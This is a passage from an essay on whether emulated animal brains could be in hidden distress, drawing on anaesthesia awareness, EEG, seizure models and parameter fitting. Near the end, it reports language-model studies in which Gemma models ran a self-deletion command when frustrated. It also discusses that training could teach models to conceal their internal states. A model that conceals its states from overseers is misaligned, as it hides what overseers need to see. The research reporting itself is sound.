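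Modern rules for animal research no longer treat stillness as evidence that an animal is not in pain. US federal regulations (eCFR) let researchers withhold pain relief if they justify it in writing, but forbid paralytics without anaesthesia in procedures that may cause more than slight pain. The University of Louisville cites national guidance that researchers should first establish the right dose of anaesthetic without the paralytic. SUNY Upstate tells its researchers to paralyse an animal only once it no longer responds to a toe pinch and, where the experiment allows, to withhold the paralytic from time to time and check again.

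These procedures work because the animal's output channel functions until the drug blocks it. A new emulation's output channel may never have worked, so a modeller has no functioning state to start from.

### Awareness under muscle relaxants

Surgical patients provide better evidence than animals paralysed with curare, because they can describe the experience afterwards. Anaesthetists often give a muscle relaxant, which stops nerves from signalling to muscles, along with the drugs that cause unconsciousness. If those drugs fail, the patient may be awake and unable to move.

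The UK's fifth National Audit Project (NAP5) collected patients' reports of such accidental awareness and compared them with a national survey of anaesthetic practice. Cook and Pandit put the overall rate at about 1 report in 19,600 general anaesthetics. The rate was 1 in 8,200 with a muscle relaxant and 1 in 135,900 without one. Anaesthetists gave relaxants in fewer than half of general anaesthetics. But according to Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo in *Neuromuscular blocking drugs*, 97 per cent of the patients whose awareness the auditors judged certain or probable had received one.

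The simplest explanation is that an unparalysed patient who begins to wake will move, and the anaesthetist will respond by giving more anaesthetic. A relaxant prevents that movement, so nobody notices. Signs that don't depend on the relaxed muscles, such as heart rate and blood pressure, are a poor substitute because surgery and other drugs also affect them. Pandit and colleagues cite a review of 271 cases of awareness in which the heart raced in only 20 per cent and blood pressure rose in only 18 per cent.

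Among these patients, 51 per cent of those who had received a muscle relaxant reported having been distressed at the time, rising to 77 per cent of those who felt both paralysis and pain. One elderly patient tried to shout and move during a knee operation but could do neither.

Paralysis may help cause awareness as well as hide it, Pandit argues in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025). When the brain sends a command to move, it keeps a copy and compares it with the sensations that come back. If the body doesn't move, the mismatch rouses the cortex, which sends stronger commands that also fail. On this theory, some of the 17-fold gap between the two rates comes from patients who would have stayed unconscious if they had been able to move.

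The theory is not yet established, but if it is correct, a blocked channel could cause distress in an emulation as well as hide it. An emulated human might be distressed simply because its body model ignored its commands. More NAP5 patients reported paralysis without pain (59) than pain without paralysis (26), and many were frightened because they did not know why they could not move.

### The isolated forearm

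NAP5 counts only patients who remembered being awake and told someone. The isolated forearm technique, which dates from the 1970s, tests for awareness during the operation itself. Before injecting the muscle relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff on one arm to keep the drug out of the forearm, so that hand can still move when the rest of the body is paralysed. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze their hand, and to squeeze twice if in pain. Bernard had used much the same method with his frogs more than a century earlier.

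Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, pooled 22 studies and found that 393 of 1,131 patients (35 per cent) responded at some point. That figure is probably too high for ordinary surgery. Most of the studies were of low quality, and the reviewers judged 16 of the 34 anaesthetic regimens inadequate.

Two large studies tested patients in several countries just after doctors had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), which is among the 22, reports that 12 of 260 patients responded to commands and 5 of the 12 signalled pain. Only half of the 12 had signs of bodily stress. In a study of 338 patients aged 18 to 40, described in the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), 11 per cent responded and about half of them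 indicated pain. No patient in either study remembered the commands afterwards.

The rate of awareness therefore depends greatly on how doctors look for it.

| How doctors looked | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to an isolated forearm | Aged 18 to 40, after intubation | 1 in 9 |
| Commands to an isolated forearm | Adults in routine practice, after intubation | 1 in 22 |
| Interviews after surgery | Several large studies | About 1 in 600 |
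| Reports that patients made themselves | General anaesthetics in the UK | 1 in 19,600 |

The rows do not measure exactly the same thing. A squeeze shows that a patient could hear and obey at that moment, which is less than full wakefulness, while the interviews and reports also require memory. Relying on later questions would miss the pain of a patient who squeezed twice to signal it but remembered nothing. It could also miss distress in an emulated human with faulty memory.

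Patients with a free hand also hardly ever use it to attract attention. Pandit notes that they typically lie still during surgery and then move their fingers when somebody asks. Although these patients could move, they did so only when prompted, so an observer who watched the free hand without speaking would have concluded that they were unconscious.

The lack of a squeeze is also hard to interpret. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* explains that, to respond, a patient has to perceive the command, be sufficiently aroused, choose an action and have a working motor pathway. When a patient doesn't squeeze, observers can't tell from that alone which of these failed. Neurologists face the same problem with covertly aware patients who seem unresponsive after a brain injury.

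### Brain measures in paralysed volunteers

Reading the brain directly still depends on the output channel, because the observer's measure is part of that channel. The measure can fail if people calibrated it under different conditions.

In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues recorded brain waves from the scalps of six volunteers in three conditions: awake and able to move, awake but paralysed, and sedated and paralysed. For each of several proposed measures of awareness, they trained a program to tell the first condition from the third, then tested it on recordings from the second.

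A measure of signal complexity had separated the two training conditions almost perfectly, but it classified every recording from the awake, paralysed volunteers as unaware. This is probably because scalp electrodes also pick up electrical activity from muscles, which are normally active in awake people, so the program had learned to treat quiet muscles as a sign of unconsciousness. A different measure, the strength of the slower alpha waves, correctly classified 93 per cent of the recordings, though Halder and colleagues doubt that it would work with every anaesthetic.

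Commercial monitors have a similar weakness. According to *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (2025), studies of the Conox in unparalysed people can be misleading about paralysed people.

An emulated brain without a body has no muscle activity. If a modeller simulated its brain waves and applied the complexity measure, the result might be "unaware" only because that activity was missing, even if the neurons were emulated faithfully.

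### Testing the channel with neutral signals

Anaesthetists can check part of a patient's output channel, the link from nerve to muscle, without waking the patient. They pass a small current through a nerve and see whether the muscle it controls twitches. Cook and Pandit found that, nationally, anaesthetists used a nerve stimulator after 38 per cent of doses of the most common type of muscle relaxant, but in only 9 per cent of comparable cases of awareness under anaesthesia. The twitch shows whether a command from the nerve could move the muscle, but not whether the patient is awake and trying to send one.

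Modellers could run similar tests on an emulation, starting with the body. With no brain attached, they could search for any combination of muscle commands that tightens the face or produces a 22-kilohertz call. If none exists, they have found a broken link without putting anyone at risk. They could then activate the descending neurons one at a time and list those that have no effect on the body. Finally, they could check the observer's measure by applying it to movements that don't signal distress, such as a sneeze, and to an artificial wince produced by driving the face muscles directly.

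Testing the expression circuits needs more care. Electrical stimulation of parts of the periaqueductal grey can cause intense fear in people, so activating the same region in a complete emulation might cause fear too. A modeller could instead copy the expression circuits and everything downstream of them into a separate program and run it without the rest of the brain, which is impossible with a living rat. The safety of this test depends on the modeller's judgement about where expression ends and feeling begins, which is especially uncertain for the periaqueductal grey.

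All these tests, like stimulating the periaqueductal grey in the tail-pinch example, bypass the link between the affective circuits and the expression circuits. A signal sent into the affective circuits instead would either put them into the state that goes with distress, so the test would not be neutral, or leave them in some other state, so it would not show what distress would do. Inducing a pleasant state would be kinder, but rats call at about 50 kilohertz when they play, and producing those calls would not prove that the route for alarm calls works.

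In the invented example, successful neutral tests of the other three links reduce the probability that a silent emulation is in distress from 26 to about 9 per cent. Repeating the tests can't reduce it further, because all the remaining doubt concerns the untested link. If that link had an even chance of being broken, the same tests would reduce the probability only from 39 to 33 per cent.

### Would anyone notice a broken channel?

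One objection is that a fault serious enough to hide distress would also spoil ordinary behaviour, so a modeller would find it without looking for distress. This is true of the parts that both kinds of behaviour share. A rat uses the same legs to walk and to limp, and the same larynx for play calls and alarm calls, so an emulation that moves and calls normally has passed some of the neutral tests. A general mistake, such as a time step that is too long, would probably show up in all behaviour.

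Higher in the nervous system, distress and ordinary action use partly separate pathways. Some people with damage to the motor cortex cannot raise one corner of the mouth when asked, but smile evenly at a joke. Damage elsewhere in the brain can cause the opposite problem, in which the face moves normally on command but not with emotion. A neurologist who tested these patients only with commands would miss the problem.

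Anaesthesia also separates kinds of movement. Pandit reports that lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no relaxant may jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but that nobody has recorded one of them obeying a spoken command. Isolated forearm patients typically obey commands but do not move in response to the incision. *Making brain monitoring routine* attributes movements in response to surgery largely to reflexes in the spinal cord, and command-following to the cortex. These cases show that one route to the muscles can work while another does not, although a reflex is not an emotional expression.

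Unnoticed faults are therefore most likely in the routes that ordinary behaviour never uses. A modeller can find these routes by recording which neurons and connections are active while the emulation walks, eats, explores and plays, then tracing every path from the affective circuits to the descending neurons. Any parts of these paths that stayed inactive are untested, however lifelike the emulation looks. The modeller can compare the wiring and synapses of those parts with a living rat's before giving the emulation a painful stimulus such as a tail pinch.

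## Distress that is signalled but may not be there

An emulated rat might also squeal when nobody has pinched it. If a marker of distress appears when there is no distress, it is a false positive, or false alarm. In the tail-pinch example, false alarms had a probability of 0.1, but their cause was left unexplained. One likely cause is a badly balanced network, in which neurons excite one another until much of the emulated brain is firing without an outside cause. It is hard to tell whether a squeal produced this way is a false alarm, because people with abnormal brain activity sometimes cry without sadness and sometimes feel real terror.

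### How a network runs away

In a healthy brain, excitation and inhibition rise and fall together. *Dynamic Balance of Excitation and Inhibition in Human and Monkey Neocortex* (2014) reports that they stayed closely matched during waking and every stage of sleep, but not during seizures.

A toy model shows how small an error can upset the balance. Let $a_t$ be the network's activity at step $t$ and $I$ a constant input. Each unit of activity causes $e$ units of excitation and $h$ units of inhibition at the next step:

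$a_{t+1} = (e - h)\,a_t + I$.

Suppose $e$ is 2, $h$ is 1.1 and $I$ is 1 (invented numbers). Each unit of activity leaves 0.9 units at the next step, and the network settles at an activity of 10. If a modeller makes inhibition 10 per cent too weak, $h$ is 0.99 and each unit leaves 1.01, so activity grows at every step until the neurons fire as fast as they can.

More realistic simulations have a similar tipping point. Du, Vegh and Reutens (2019), in *Small changes in synaptic gain lead to seizure-like activity in neuronal network*, simulated groups of cortical neurons and found a clear boundary between quiet, irregular activity and strong, rhythmic activity. Near it, slightly strengthening excitation or weakening inhibition greatly changed the activity. Modellers can't avoid this by keeping the network far from the boundary, because the simulated neurons responded strongly to stimulation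 only near it.

According to *The role of network connectivity on epileptiform activity*, model networks connected like real tissue are less prone to seizure-like activity than those with the usual simplified wiring. But a model built from a connectome can still produce abnormal activity. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a 172,433-neuron model of a female fly's nervous system, using parameters that Shiu and colleagues had published. An odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which encode smells in the mushroom body, in a living fly, but it activated 68 per cent in the model. Even weak input was enough to start this activity, and 67 per cent of the cells kept firing after the input stopped.

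Most of the fault came from 105 neurons in the fly's smell centre. In the animal, neurons of this kind excite others largely through electrical contacts. The model lacks these contacts and treated the neurons' chemical synapses as full-strength excitation. When Minnick and colleagues cut the strength of those synapses to 15 per cent, the share of active Kenyon cells fell to a realistic level. The simulated fly's behaviour had not revealed the problem. Before the correction, it had reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in its arenas with the help of a hand-written steering rule.

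### From runaway activity to a frightened body

Runaway activity can produce false signs of distress if it reaches the circuits that drive distress behaviour, and it may not need to be well organised to do so. *Sleep medicine* describes a theory that the brain stores ready-made movement patterns below the cortex, which the frontal lobe normally suppresses and a seizure can release. That would explain the seizures described in *Fearful arousals in sleep terrors and sleep-related hypermotor epileptic seizures*, in which some people look frightened or angry while making coordinated boxing or pedalling movements. The mechanism is still largely speculative.

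An emulation with a trained body controller is probably more prone than a person to false signs of distress. The digital sphinx's decoder turned a worm's neural activity into a fly's walk, and an escape controller could likewise turn a burst of noise into a convincing leap.

Noise can also produce false versions of subtler markers, such as learned avoidance. Flies learn to avoid an odour when dopamine arrives while its Kenyon cells are active, which weakens those cells' connections to neurons that drive approach. Minnick and colleagues gave their simulated flies the dopamine signal without the odour. This should have taught them nothing about the odour, but most of the Kenyon cells were firing anyway, so their connections weakened too. Afterwards none of the 20 flies reached the odour source, the same result as in flies given the signal and the odour together. With the corrected synapses,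 all 20 flies given the signal alone still went to the odour. An observer who saw only the uncorrected flies' avoidance would have wrongly concluded that something bad had happened to them around that odour.

### Crying, terror and empty activity

Clinicians have met abnormal brain activity in people who can say how they feel, and their patients fall into three groups.

Some patients express an emotion they do not feel. In pseudobulbar affect, which can follow a stroke, a head injury or a disease such as multiple sclerosis, people suddenly laugh or cry in a way that doesn't match their mood. *Pseudobulbar Affect* (De Faria Sousa and Espinosa, 2025) explains that the damage removes the usual inhibition of the parts of the brainstem that produce laughing and crying. *Crying spells triggered by thumb-index rubbing after thalamic stroke* (Bassani, Rosazza and colleagues, 2017) describes a 77-year-old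 man who cried, without any matching emotion, when he rubbed his right thumb and index finger together.

Tears, flushing and bodily arousal often accompany the outbursts, so several signs of sadness can appear together in someone who isn't sad. Doctors often mistake the condition for depression. In a study of more than 2,500 patients cited by De Faria Sousa and Espinosa, about a third had symptoms like these but fewer than 10 per cent had received a diagnosis or treatment. Antidepressants reduce the crying, which might seem to confirm depression, but *Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) reports that they work faster here than on depression and apparently by a different mechanism. An emulated rat that stopped squealing after a simulated drug could be misread in the same way. Many patients find their outbursts embarrassing and frustrating, so crying without sadness can still cause distress.

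Crying seizures are a less clear example. Bassani and colleagues list them among the rare causes of crying without emotion, but *A Case Report of Dacrystic Seizures in the Psychiatric Emergency Services Department* includes a feeling of distress among their typical features, and White says patients occasionally report real sadness. Presumably the same weeping comes with a feeling in some patients and not in others.

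In other patients, abnormal neural activity causes a real feeling. *The localization and lateralization of fear aura and its surgical prognostic value* cites studies in which 7 to 36 per cent of people with focal epilepsy (seizures that start in one part of the brain) reported fear as a seizure began. The rate depends heavily on which patients the researchers chose. *Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia* describes a man who loudly expressed a fear of dying during his seizures. He spoke Urdu or English to his mother but only English to the staff, so he evidently knew whom he was talking to. Afterwards he remembered none of it. A stroke or spinal cord injury can similarly cause central pain, which may feel like burning in an uninjured limb.

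In a third group, unusual activity in a region linked to emotion produces neither an emotional expression nor a feeling. *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects* reports an experiment on the amygdala, which is closely associated with fear. The patients could not reliably tell real stimulation from a sham, and none reported an emotion during 80 trials, yet the stimulation improved their memory for objects a day later. A monitor that treated any unusual amygdala activity as fear would have given a false alarm here. It would sometimes be right in other cases, because *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions* reports that stimulating the amygdala can evoke emotions, as well as changes in breathing and heart function.

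Seizures in which people lose consciousness and make automatic movements may also belong in this third group, but they are harder to classify because many of these patients have some amnesia afterwards. The man who feared he was dying could not remember his terror either. The best evidence that a patient felt nothing comes from people who are awake and can say so at once, which an emulated rat cannot do.

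### What noise does and does not settle

Tracing a squeal to random spikes explains how it started but leaves open whether the rat felt anything, because the clinical cases show that abnormal brain activity can cause real fear.

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, wanted to punish a simulated fly, but the model had no sensors for pain, so Asis sent randomly timed spikes, averaging 100 a second, into 12 dopamine neurons while presenting an odour. Activating these neurons works as punishment in living flies. After 30 trials, the response of the neurons that drive approach to the odour had fallen from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3. It fell in all five runs, each with different random spikes, while the response to an unpunished odour changed little.

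The spikes carried no information about any injury, but they had an orderly effect because of where they arrived. Asis wrote the learning rule and chose which neurons to stimulate, so the result is not evidence either way about whether the model feels punished. It does show that randomly generated activity can function as a punishment.

The same uncertainty arises in people who receive deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat movement disorders. White cites patients in whom it produced laughter with real mirth and others in whom it produced crying without sadness. But *A Neuroanatomy of Positive Affect Display* describes a woman who had 10 to 12 bursts of laughter a day after her stimulation began, typically in tense situations, and felt tense and nervous throughout. Her doctors could not have told whether she was amused just from knowing that an electrode set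 off the laughter.

Sandberg thinks that internal activity unlike the real animal's is a reason not to treat an emulation like that animal. He also told Ars Technica that seizure-like activity would be more worrying. These views seem to conflict, since a seizure is also unlike an animal's normal activity. One way to reconcile them is to ask whether the abnormal activity also occurs in living brains. If an emulation's neurons all fell silent, or fired in a pattern no animal has ever shown, there would be little reason to expect it to have an animal's feelings. But seizures do occur in living brains, and some are frightening.

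"Seizure-like" still covers too many different states to be a good warning sign. *Profiles of resting state functional connectivity in temporal lobe epilepsy* distinguishes seizures in which patients stay aware, and can often talk, from those in which they lose consciousness or have altered awareness. Modellers should therefore be more worried when runaway activity occupies one region and the rest of the brain keeps working, as in the fly model with the overactive mushroom body. Flies may feel nothing, but an emulated rat with a similar fault in its affective circuits could be awake, able to walk about and afraid.

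### Counting real and false alarms

Even a fairly good marker gives mostly false alarms if distress is rare. Suppose modellers run an emulation 1,000 times and it is in distress in 10 of the runs. Their marker flags 80 per cent of the distressed runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others (the numbers are invented). It therefore flags 8 distressed runs and about 50 of the other 990, so about 14 per cent of the alarms are real. If noise raises the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent, the marker wrongly flags 198 runs and the share of real alarms falls to about 4 per cent.

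This second calculation assumes that the noise never causes distress, but the modellers do not know this. Noise has added about 150 alarms. If a fifth of them came from real fear, like that of some epilepsy patients, there would be 38 real alarms among the 206.

| Case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little noise | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| More noise, which never causes distress | 8 | 198 | 4% |
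| More noise, which causes distress in a fifth of the extra alarms | 38 | 168 | 18% |

The modellers would see 206 alarms in both noisy cases, so they could not tell from the count whether noise had made the marker less reliable or made the emulation distressed more often.

A second marker would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, but runaway activity is likely to set off several markers at once, just as pseudobulbar affect produces tears, flushing and arousal together. Suppose the second marker also appears in 80 per cent of distressed runs, 90 per cent of the extra alarms caused by noise and 5 per cent of the other false alarms. If the noise never causes distress, requiring both markers raises the share of alarms that are real only from 3.9 to 4.5 per cent.

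### Ignoring an alarm or stopping the run

Alarms can be worth acting on even when most of them are false. In the example with little noise, stopping every flagged run means stopping about 58 runs to end 8 episodes of distress, which is worth doing if an episode is more than about 7 times as bad as losing a run. With more noise that never causes distress, the threshold rises to about 26 times, which severe pain may still exceed.

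Ignoring a real sign of distress could also be worse in an emulation than in an animal. Most seizures in people end by themselves within minutes. The overactive fly model had no such limit, and its Kenyon cells kept firing without input. An emulated rat in the same condition might stay afraid for as long as the program ran. Eon Systems said in March 2026 that nobody knows what its fly experiences, and that it was working to give the fly a rich environment. That is a considerate response to boredom or confinement, but it would not necessarily relieve fear caused by a faulty synapse inside the network.

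Stopping every noisy run has drawbacks too. Early emulations will probably be the noisiest, so a strict stopping rule would most hinder the research needed to correct them. If an emulation has a life worth continuing, deleting it may also harm it. Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical problems.

A general policy of caution doesn't settle which downside matters more. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* that, where denying consciousness might cause harm, people should proceed as if small pieces of lab-grown human brain tissue were conscious and ask what kinds of experience they could have. Applied to an emulated rat, this would mean researchers couldn't ignore the squeal on the ground that software feels nothing, but they would still have to ask whether it came with fear or with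 no feeling at all.

Modellers can pause an emulation and save its state instead of deleting it. If a paused emulation feels nothing, as seems likely, pausing ends any distress at once and loses only time. The modellers can then search the recorded activity for where the excess began and how far it spread, without running the emulation again. If they find a synapse that is too strong or an inhibitory cell with the wrong sign, they should correct it whether or not the alarm was real. Turning down the squealing circuit would also stop the alarm but leave any fear in place.

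## How fitting to behaviour can hide distress

Modellers set many of an emulation's free parameters with automatic procedures. A procedure that compares only behaviour can stop an emulated rat's squealing by correcting the fault that caused its distress, or by turning down the squealing circuit and leaving the distress in place. The rat behaves the same way in both cases, so the modellers may not notice that the distress remains.

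### Targets, errors and optimisers

To fit a model, a modeller needs a target for it to reproduce, such as recordings of a living rat. A formula called the error measure turns the mismatch between model and target into a single number, and a procedure called the optimiser changes the free parameters to make that number smaller.

Neuroscientists used to do the optimiser's job by hand. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, they adjusted a few values until a model neuron fired at about the right rate. With hundreds of parameters, modellers often use gradient descent instead. The program calculates how the error $E$ would change if a parameter $\theta$ were slightly larger, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

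$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \dfrac{\partial E}{\partial \theta}$,

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It does this for every parameter at once and repeats until the error stops falling.

With enough data, gradient descent can find the right values for a neuron model. *Efficient optimization of ODE neuron models using gradient descent* (2024) describes a test on a simulated neuron branch whose true ion-channel values the researchers knew. They reset the model to different values, and within 200 rounds gradient descent had matched the branch's output and roughly recovered the true values. But they had stimulated and recorded every segment of the branch. Someone who fits a rat emulation mainly to the rat's behaviour has far less information about these values.

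The error measure that Sourmpis and colleagues used for their models of the cortex has three parts. It adds up the difference between each model neuron's average activity and that of its recorded counterpart, the difference between model and recording in how the whole population's activity varies from trial to trial, and a penalty for needlessly strong connections.

### Why calm behaviour scores better

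An emulation that looks distressed tends to lose out during fitting, for four reasons.

The reference data usually come from calm animals. Experimenters get an animal used to the equipment before they record, and they often discard sessions in which it struggles, because movement spoils the images. An emulated rat that squeals in its cage will therefore match the data badly. If the living rat was content in the same cage, the emulation is wrong and needs to change. However, the data show only that the squealing should stop, and several changes would stop it.

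The error measure may also penalise unusual behaviour, even when the emulation produces the right amount of it. Suppose a living rat squealed in 1 of 100 recorded minutes, for reasons the modeller can't reconstruct. An emulation that never squeals is wrong about one minute, while one that squeals just as often, but in a different minute, is wrong about two. An error measure that compares behaviour minute by minute will rate the silent one as more accurate. Comparing the distribution of behaviour across sessions, as Sourmpis and colleagues do for neural activity, avoids this problem.

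Modellers add stability terms, such as the penalty for strong connections, partly to prevent runaway activity. If the reference data never include a squeal, the penalty can shrink the connections that produce squealing towards zero without worsening the match. It can do the same to the connections that carry pain signals into the affective circuits. Which set weakens more depends on how tightly the other data constrain each one.

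Finally, developers may treat a distressed-looking run as a bug. If an emulated rat cowers in a corner, a developer would naturally restart it with different starting values. Even a developer who pays no attention to distress may discard such runs by keeping only the best performers. Lappalainen and colleagues selected their ten best visual models in this way, which was reasonable for a study of vision. In an emulated rat, the same choice would tend to remove visible distress, since pain interrupts whatever an animal is doing. *FlyHack* (2026) examines how much conclusions about that visual model depend on which trained version a researcher picks. Conclusions about distress would be worth checking in the same way.

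### One thousand parameter sets

An invented example shows what this selection does. A modeller has 1,000 parameter sets for an emulated rat. The rat is distressed in 300 of them and shows it in 200 of those. It is not distressed in the other 700, but it looks distressed in 50 of them.

Suppose the modeller discards every set that looks distressed. That leaves 750, of which 100, or 13 per cent, are distressed.

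Now suppose an optimiser adjusts the distressed-looking sets until they look calm. In 60 of the 200 openly distressed sets, it corrects the cause and the distress goes away. In the other 140, it removes only the outward signs, and the distress remains. The 50 false alarms also come to look calm.

| | Distressed and showing it | Distressed but calm-looking | Undistressed but looking distressed | Undistressed and calm-looking | Share distressed |
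|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | 200 | 100 | 50 | 650 | 30% |
| After discarding | 0 | 100 | 0 | 650 | 13% |
| After adjusting | 0 | 240 | 0 | 760 | 24% |

Fitting reduced the share of distressed sets in both cases, but it also removed the evidence of the distress that remained. Before fitting, a set that looked distressed had an 80 per cent chance of being distressed, so the modeller had a reason to investigate it. After fitting, every set looked calm, so the modeller could not tell from behaviour which ones were distressed.

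Adjusting the sets also makes a calm appearance less reliable. Before fitting, 13 per cent of the calm-looking sets were distressed. Discarding the sets that do not look calm leaves that figure unchanged, but adjustment raises it to 24 per cent. A modeller who had somehow measured the figure before fitting and kept using it afterwards would underestimate the risk by almost half.

Adjusting would leave a smaller share of distressed sets than discarding only if it relieved distress in at least 167 of the 200. Which method leaves the smaller share therefore depends on how often the optimiser relieves distress rather than only hiding the signs of it.

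### When fitting relieves and when it silences

In the two-step circuit, a pinch $x$ produces an internal state $h = a \cdot x$, which produces a flinch $y = b \cdot h$. Suppose that in the living rat $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, so a pinch of 2 gives an internal state of 2 and a flinch of 4. The emulation has a fault in the first connection that raises $a$ to 4, while $b$ is still 2. The same pinch then gives an internal state of 8, above the level of 5 that counts as distress in this example, and a flinch of 16.

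The modeller fits the emulation to the flinch, using the error $E = (y - 4)^2$. The two gradients are:

$\dfrac{\partial E}{\partial a} = 2(y-4)\,b\,x$, and $\dfrac{\partial E}{\partial b} = 2(y-4)\,a\,x$.

Each connection changes at a rate proportional to the strength of the other. Since $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 2, the optimiser initially reduces $b$ twice as fast as $a$, and this ratio grows as $b$ shrinks. If the steps are small, $a^2 - b^2$ stays at 12. Fitting ends with $a$ at about 3.5 and $b$ at about 0.57. The flinch is now exactly right, but the internal state has fallen only from 8 to 7. The optimiser has mostly weakened the healthy connection, because the faulty one was stronger.

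The result changes if the modeller frees different parameters or includes different things in the error measure.

| What the optimiser may change | Final $a$ | Final $b$ | Internal state $h$ | Flinch $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the faulty emulation) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Only $b$ | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Both, fitted to the flinch | 3.5 | 0.57 | 7 | 4 |
| One constant that scales both | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
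| Only $a$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both, fitted to the flinch and to $h$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If fitting can change only the output side, it can suppress signs of distress but cannot directly relieve the distress. This is true of a trained decoder like the one in the digital sphinx, however natural the movements become. Fitting a single constant for the whole brain, like the one in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, makes it harder to weaken one link selectively. In this example, it brings the internal state below the threshold, though the state remains at twice the living rat's value. The visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues has a separate strength for each kind of connection, so fitting could weaken an expressive link on its own.

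If the modeller adds a stability term, such as a small penalty on $a^2 + b^2$, to the fit with both connections free, the optimiser will slowly move them towards equal strength, about 1.4 each, and the internal state will fall to about 2.8. The same penalty that erases an unused expressive link can therefore also correct an overactive one. A penalty on strong activity in the affective circuits would reduce the distress more directly, but it would also weaken an emulated rat's ordinary response to a real pinch.

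Fitting can also cause the opposite error. If the fault is in expression, with $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 8, the internal state starts at the correct value of 2. The same optimiser mostly reduces $a$, which lowers the internal state to about 0.5. The emulation then flinches by the right amount, but its internal response to the pinch is far too weak.

### An analogy from language models

Today's emulations show too little distress behaviour to test this properly, but several groups have trained language models to express less distress. These experiments are only an analogy, because a language model learned emotional language from text, has no affective circuits copied from an animal, and may feel nothing. But the experiments do show what can happen inside a network when someone trains it to suppress an output.

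In the most thorough experiment, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026, *Gemma Needs Help*) gave several models, including Google's Gemma, impossible puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight rounds, more than 70 per cent of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 5 or higher, compared with under 1 per cent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Some replies deteriorated into capital letters and rows of sad faces.

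The team then assembled 280 pairs of replies to the same puzzles, one calm and one frustrated, and trained Gemma to make the calm reply more likely and the frustrated one less likely. Across all their tests, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent.

To find out whether this training had changed more than the wording, they repeated it on only some of the network's layers, which process text in sequence. Training the last 20 layers, closest to the output, was not enough, but training only layers 30 to 35, near the middle, worked almost as well as training all of them. They also measured how strongly the middle layers favoured about 1,200 emotion words, compared with ordinary conversation. In frustrated conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal before training and about 0.5 after, even when the original and trained models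 processed the same frustrated text.

This looks more like relief than silencing, but neither test is conclusive. A change in the middle layers could remove a state or only break the link between the state and its expression, and a measure based on emotion words could miss a state that no longer produces them. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions would be hard to detect, because a detector can be checked only against the emotion in the text. The training was also less effective once a breakdown had begun. When the trained model had to continue a reply that was already highly frustrated, 38 per cent of its continuations still scored 5 or higher.

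A smaller independent experiment found signs of the opposite. In *gemma-2-9b-it DGS Phase-4 DPO adapter*, the developer ebt005 asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model multiple-choice questions and, when it answered correctly, sent a hostile message falsely telling it that it was wrong. One copy of the model was trained to avoid distressed replies, and a placebo copy was trained only to prefer shorter ones. Distress language fell by 65.8 per cent in the first copy and by 34.2 per cent in the placebo. But the hostile message still changed how strongly the first copy favoured its chosen answer over the alternatives by as much as it had before training.

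That result is weak evidence of hidden distress. The experiment's plan, fixed in advance, was to interpret the other measures only if the training removed 80 per cent of the distress language, and the training removed less than that. A change in the model's preference between answers may also have nothing to do with distress. The placebo result is more useful for emulation, because training the model to prefer brevity removed a third of the distress language even though that training didn't target distress. A modeller who fits an emulated rat to an unrelated target could also weaken a distress marker by accident.

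Without internal measurements, it is impossible to tell whether training has relieved distress or only silenced its expression. Shah's *Gemma Gets Help* describes another training method that cut Gemma's expressed frustration over 20 rounds of rejection by 86 per cent. When the models could run a command to delete themselves, the untrained model did so in 49 per cent of conversations about maths puzzles, and the trained model never did. Both results describe behaviour, so they fit a calmer model and also one that had learned not to show frustration.

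Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, warn that penalising emotional expression may teach a model to conceal its internal states, though they did not test this. They did find that after Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained to be an assistant, its internal representations of brooding and gloom were more active than before, and those of playfulness and spite were less active. The researchers suggest this may be a side effect of training against flattery and hostility. A developer who discouraged excitable behaviour in an emulation might similarly produce low mood, which is harder to see.

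### Holding back distress data

The simplest protection is to keep some evidence about distress out of the fitting. Suppose the modeller has never fitted the emulation's sleep, and disturbed sleep appears in 70 per cent of distressed parameter sets and 10 per cent of the others. Of the 1,000 calm-looking sets that the optimiser produced, 168 distressed sets and 76 others show disturbed sleep. A set with disturbed sleep therefore has a 69 per cent chance of being distressed, compared with about 10 per cent for a set with normal sleep. This recovers much of the information that the fitting removed.

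Sleep works as a check only while it has no influence on which versions are kept. If the modeller starts rejecting versions that sleep badly, sleep becomes part of the target and no longer works as a check. The check also fails if the optimiser weakened a link that squealing and disturbed sleep both depend on.

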